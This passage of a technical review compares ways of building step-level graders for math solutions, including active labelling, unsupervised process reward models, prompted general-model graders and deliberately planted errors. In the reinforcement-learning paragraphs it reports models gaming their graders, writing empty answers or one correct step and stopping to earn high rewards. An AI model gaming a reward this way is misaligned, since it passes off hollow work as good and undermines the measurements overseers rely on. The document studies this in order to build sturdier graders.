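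On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM scored 67.3 on ProcessBench with half the labels, matching the score from labelling everything. At that point it was 3.3 points ahead of random selection. The researchers then applied it to 1.06 million more solutions, labelled 563,030 of them and reached the score of 75.0 shown in the table above.

By their estimation method, the labels took about 1.2 billion generated tokens, compared with 20.7 billion for the grader in the third row. Most of the reduction comes from dropping the continuations, which require eight attempts from every step. Selection accounts for only a small part, since labelling every solution with QwQ would have taken about 2.2 billion tokens.

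Selecting solutions by uncertainty misses the grader's confident mistakes. If all 32 output layers give the first step of the near miss a 97% chance of being sound, the solution is never selected for labelling, even though a label would correct a serious error. Lightman and colleagues looked for these confident mistakes, but they needed an answer key to find them.

### Replacing the labels with a model's own probabilities

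Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used no step labels and no answer key. They asked a general model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to mark each step "+" or "−", and used the probabilities it gave to the two symbols. If the first error is at step j, the score of that hypothesis is

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t), summed over the steps t before j

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two marks. The score for "no error" is the sum of log p⁺ over all the steps. Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.4 after the near miss combines the percentages, and 0.9 after the multiplication that follows. An error at step 1 then scores log 0.6, or −0.5. No error scores −1.0 and an error at step 2 scores −3.2, so step 1 is the best guess.

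The researchers scored about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. But if every solution has the same mark, the next mark is easy to predict, and the batch scores well even if the marks are wrong. They therefore added a penalty for batches in which too many solutions are marked "wrong from the first step" or "no error". Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a process reward model, built on the same Qwen model, to propose error positions with high joint scores.

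The trained grader averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 when the original model scored each solution separately. That baseline is weak because the model had to answer with a single symbol, without reasoning first. The trained grader located the error in only 44% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 34% of flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may do worse than the best supervised graders at this task, and they give no ProcessBench score for the supervised version they trained on the same solutions.

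When choosing the best of eight solutions, the unsupervised version of the grader averaged 60.1% and the supervised version 60.0%. The eight other supervised graders tested scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while perfect choices would have scored 69.1%. Because all ten graders finished within a point of one another, these scores are weak evidence of how good any of them is.

In reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model rewarded only by the supervised grader learned within 50 updates to write empty or meaningless answers, which the grader scored highly. With the unsupervised grader, training ran to the end, and the model averaged 54.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training on an answer check. However, a general-purpose Qwen model learned to exploit the unsupervised grader by writing one correct step and stopping.

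To find the cause, the researchers used ordinary supervised training on another grader, but with labels from the unsupervised grader. This new grader did not give high rewards to empty answers, so the difference came mainly from the labels rather than the training method. Why those labels help is still unclear. Adding answers without content to the training set, as Zhao and colleagues did for judges, might fix the supervised grader more directly.

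"Unsupervised" here means that the method used no labels. Its training solutions still contained errors, since they came from PRM800K, which consists largely of convincing wrong answers. The experiment does not show how well the method would work on an unselected sample of solutions.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, found another substitute for labels in "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each word or word fragment to a few specialised parts of the network. They noticed that this routing tends to be more concentrated and steadier on good steps, and trained a grader to predict a score based on it. When solvers used the grader to decide which step to redo, they did about 1.5 points better on average than with graders trained on continuations or on Lee and colleagues' method. However, they rescale the scores within each solution,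 so even a flawless solution has a lowest-scoring step. The score can therefore help locate the step to check first, but it can't establish whether any step is wrong.

### Asking a general model to grade

The simplest option is to prompt a general model instead of training a grader. In Duan and colleagues' comparison on ProcessBench, prompted general models beat the trained graders. QwQ-32B scored 81.6 and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, while the best process reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. ActPRM, which was trained on QwQ's labels, scored more than six points lower than QwQ.

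The gap is wider on newer problems. On Hard2Verify, the same 72-billion-parameter grader's score for finding the first error fell to 37.3, while GPT-5 scored 69.7 with only a prompt. But general models can also do badly; Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues found that weak graders fail by accepting nearly every step, and that graders' rankings roughly follow their ability to solve hard problems.

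Stronger models from 2026 still make this mistake on advanced proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives credit only if a grader's verdict and its reasons both agree with the experts'. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, at 65.1, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.0. Claude accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.2 rejected 65% of the invalid proofs, but for the right reasons in only 51% of cases.

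General models do far better when they can check specific criteria against a record. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 graded the work of AI agents on 2,586 criteria and reached F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.95.

These comparisons mostly set large general models against small trained ones, so they do not show whether training would improve a given model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) comes closer to answering that. It reports tests of OSVerify, a system in which one stage proposes errors and a "validator" checks them, with gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model throughout. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method caught while wrongly flagging at most 5% of valid ones:

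| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompted verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify, prompted only | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Training the validator on labelled errors helped a great deal on Putnam100, but changed the results on the other two sets by two or three proofs each. FirstProof-Eval is the cleaner test because the researchers kept its problems out of the training data. Most of the improvement over a single verdict came from organising the work better, although the trained validator reached the same accuracy with about a quarter of the computing power.

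The main reason to keep training small graders is that they use less compute. QwQ generated about 1,900 tokens for each solution it labelled, whereas a process reward model scores every step in one forward pass.

A model that is simply prompted to grade has already seen flawed examples in training, so it isn't evidence that a grader can do without them. Its pre-training text includes wrong answers on forums, the replies that correct them, and teachers' accounts of common mistakes. Reasoning models have usually also had reinforcement learning, in which their own failed attempts earned lower rewards than their successes. To test whether a grader can do without flawed examples entirely, researchers would need a model that had never been trained on mistakes or corrections, which would be very hard to build.

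### Where planted errors still have an advantage

Planting errors is most useful when natural ones are too rare to collect. If one program in 10,000 contains a fault that deletes a user's files, a developer would have to examine about a million programs to find 100 examples. A programmer could plant 100 in a few days. However, a grader trained on planted faults may still miss real ones.

Tasks without checkable answers, such as proofs, are another case. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs so that each proof should lose a chosen number of points under the official marking scheme. People wrote a first set of 48 proofs. For a larger set, Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors, criticised the result and revised it until the flaws matched the intended grade.

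Training on the larger set raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's agreement with the intended grades from 0.02 to 0.35, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 0.36 to 0.47, when both had the reference solution and the marking scheme. These scores use a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Without the solution and scheme, agreement stayed below 0.1 even after training. The researchers describe the result as better agreement with experts, but they tested the models on planted errors of the same kind, so it does not show that the models would grade natural proofs any better.

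Planted errors are also useful for testing a grader, whatever it was trained on. To measure how many errors a grader misses, a tester has to know about errors that the grader did not report. In natural work, the tester knows only about the mistakes that experts found, which is a serious limit when the work is too hard for them to check fully. Someone who plants an error knows it is there and can vary its type and severity. The intended grade still needs checking. When experts graded 50 of the proofs that Claude had altered, they gave exactly the intended grade in 67% of cases and came within one point of it in 83%. On the 48 human-made proofs, no prompted model reached an agreement of 0.70 with the experts' grades, even with the marking scheme, while the two human annotators agreed at 0.76.
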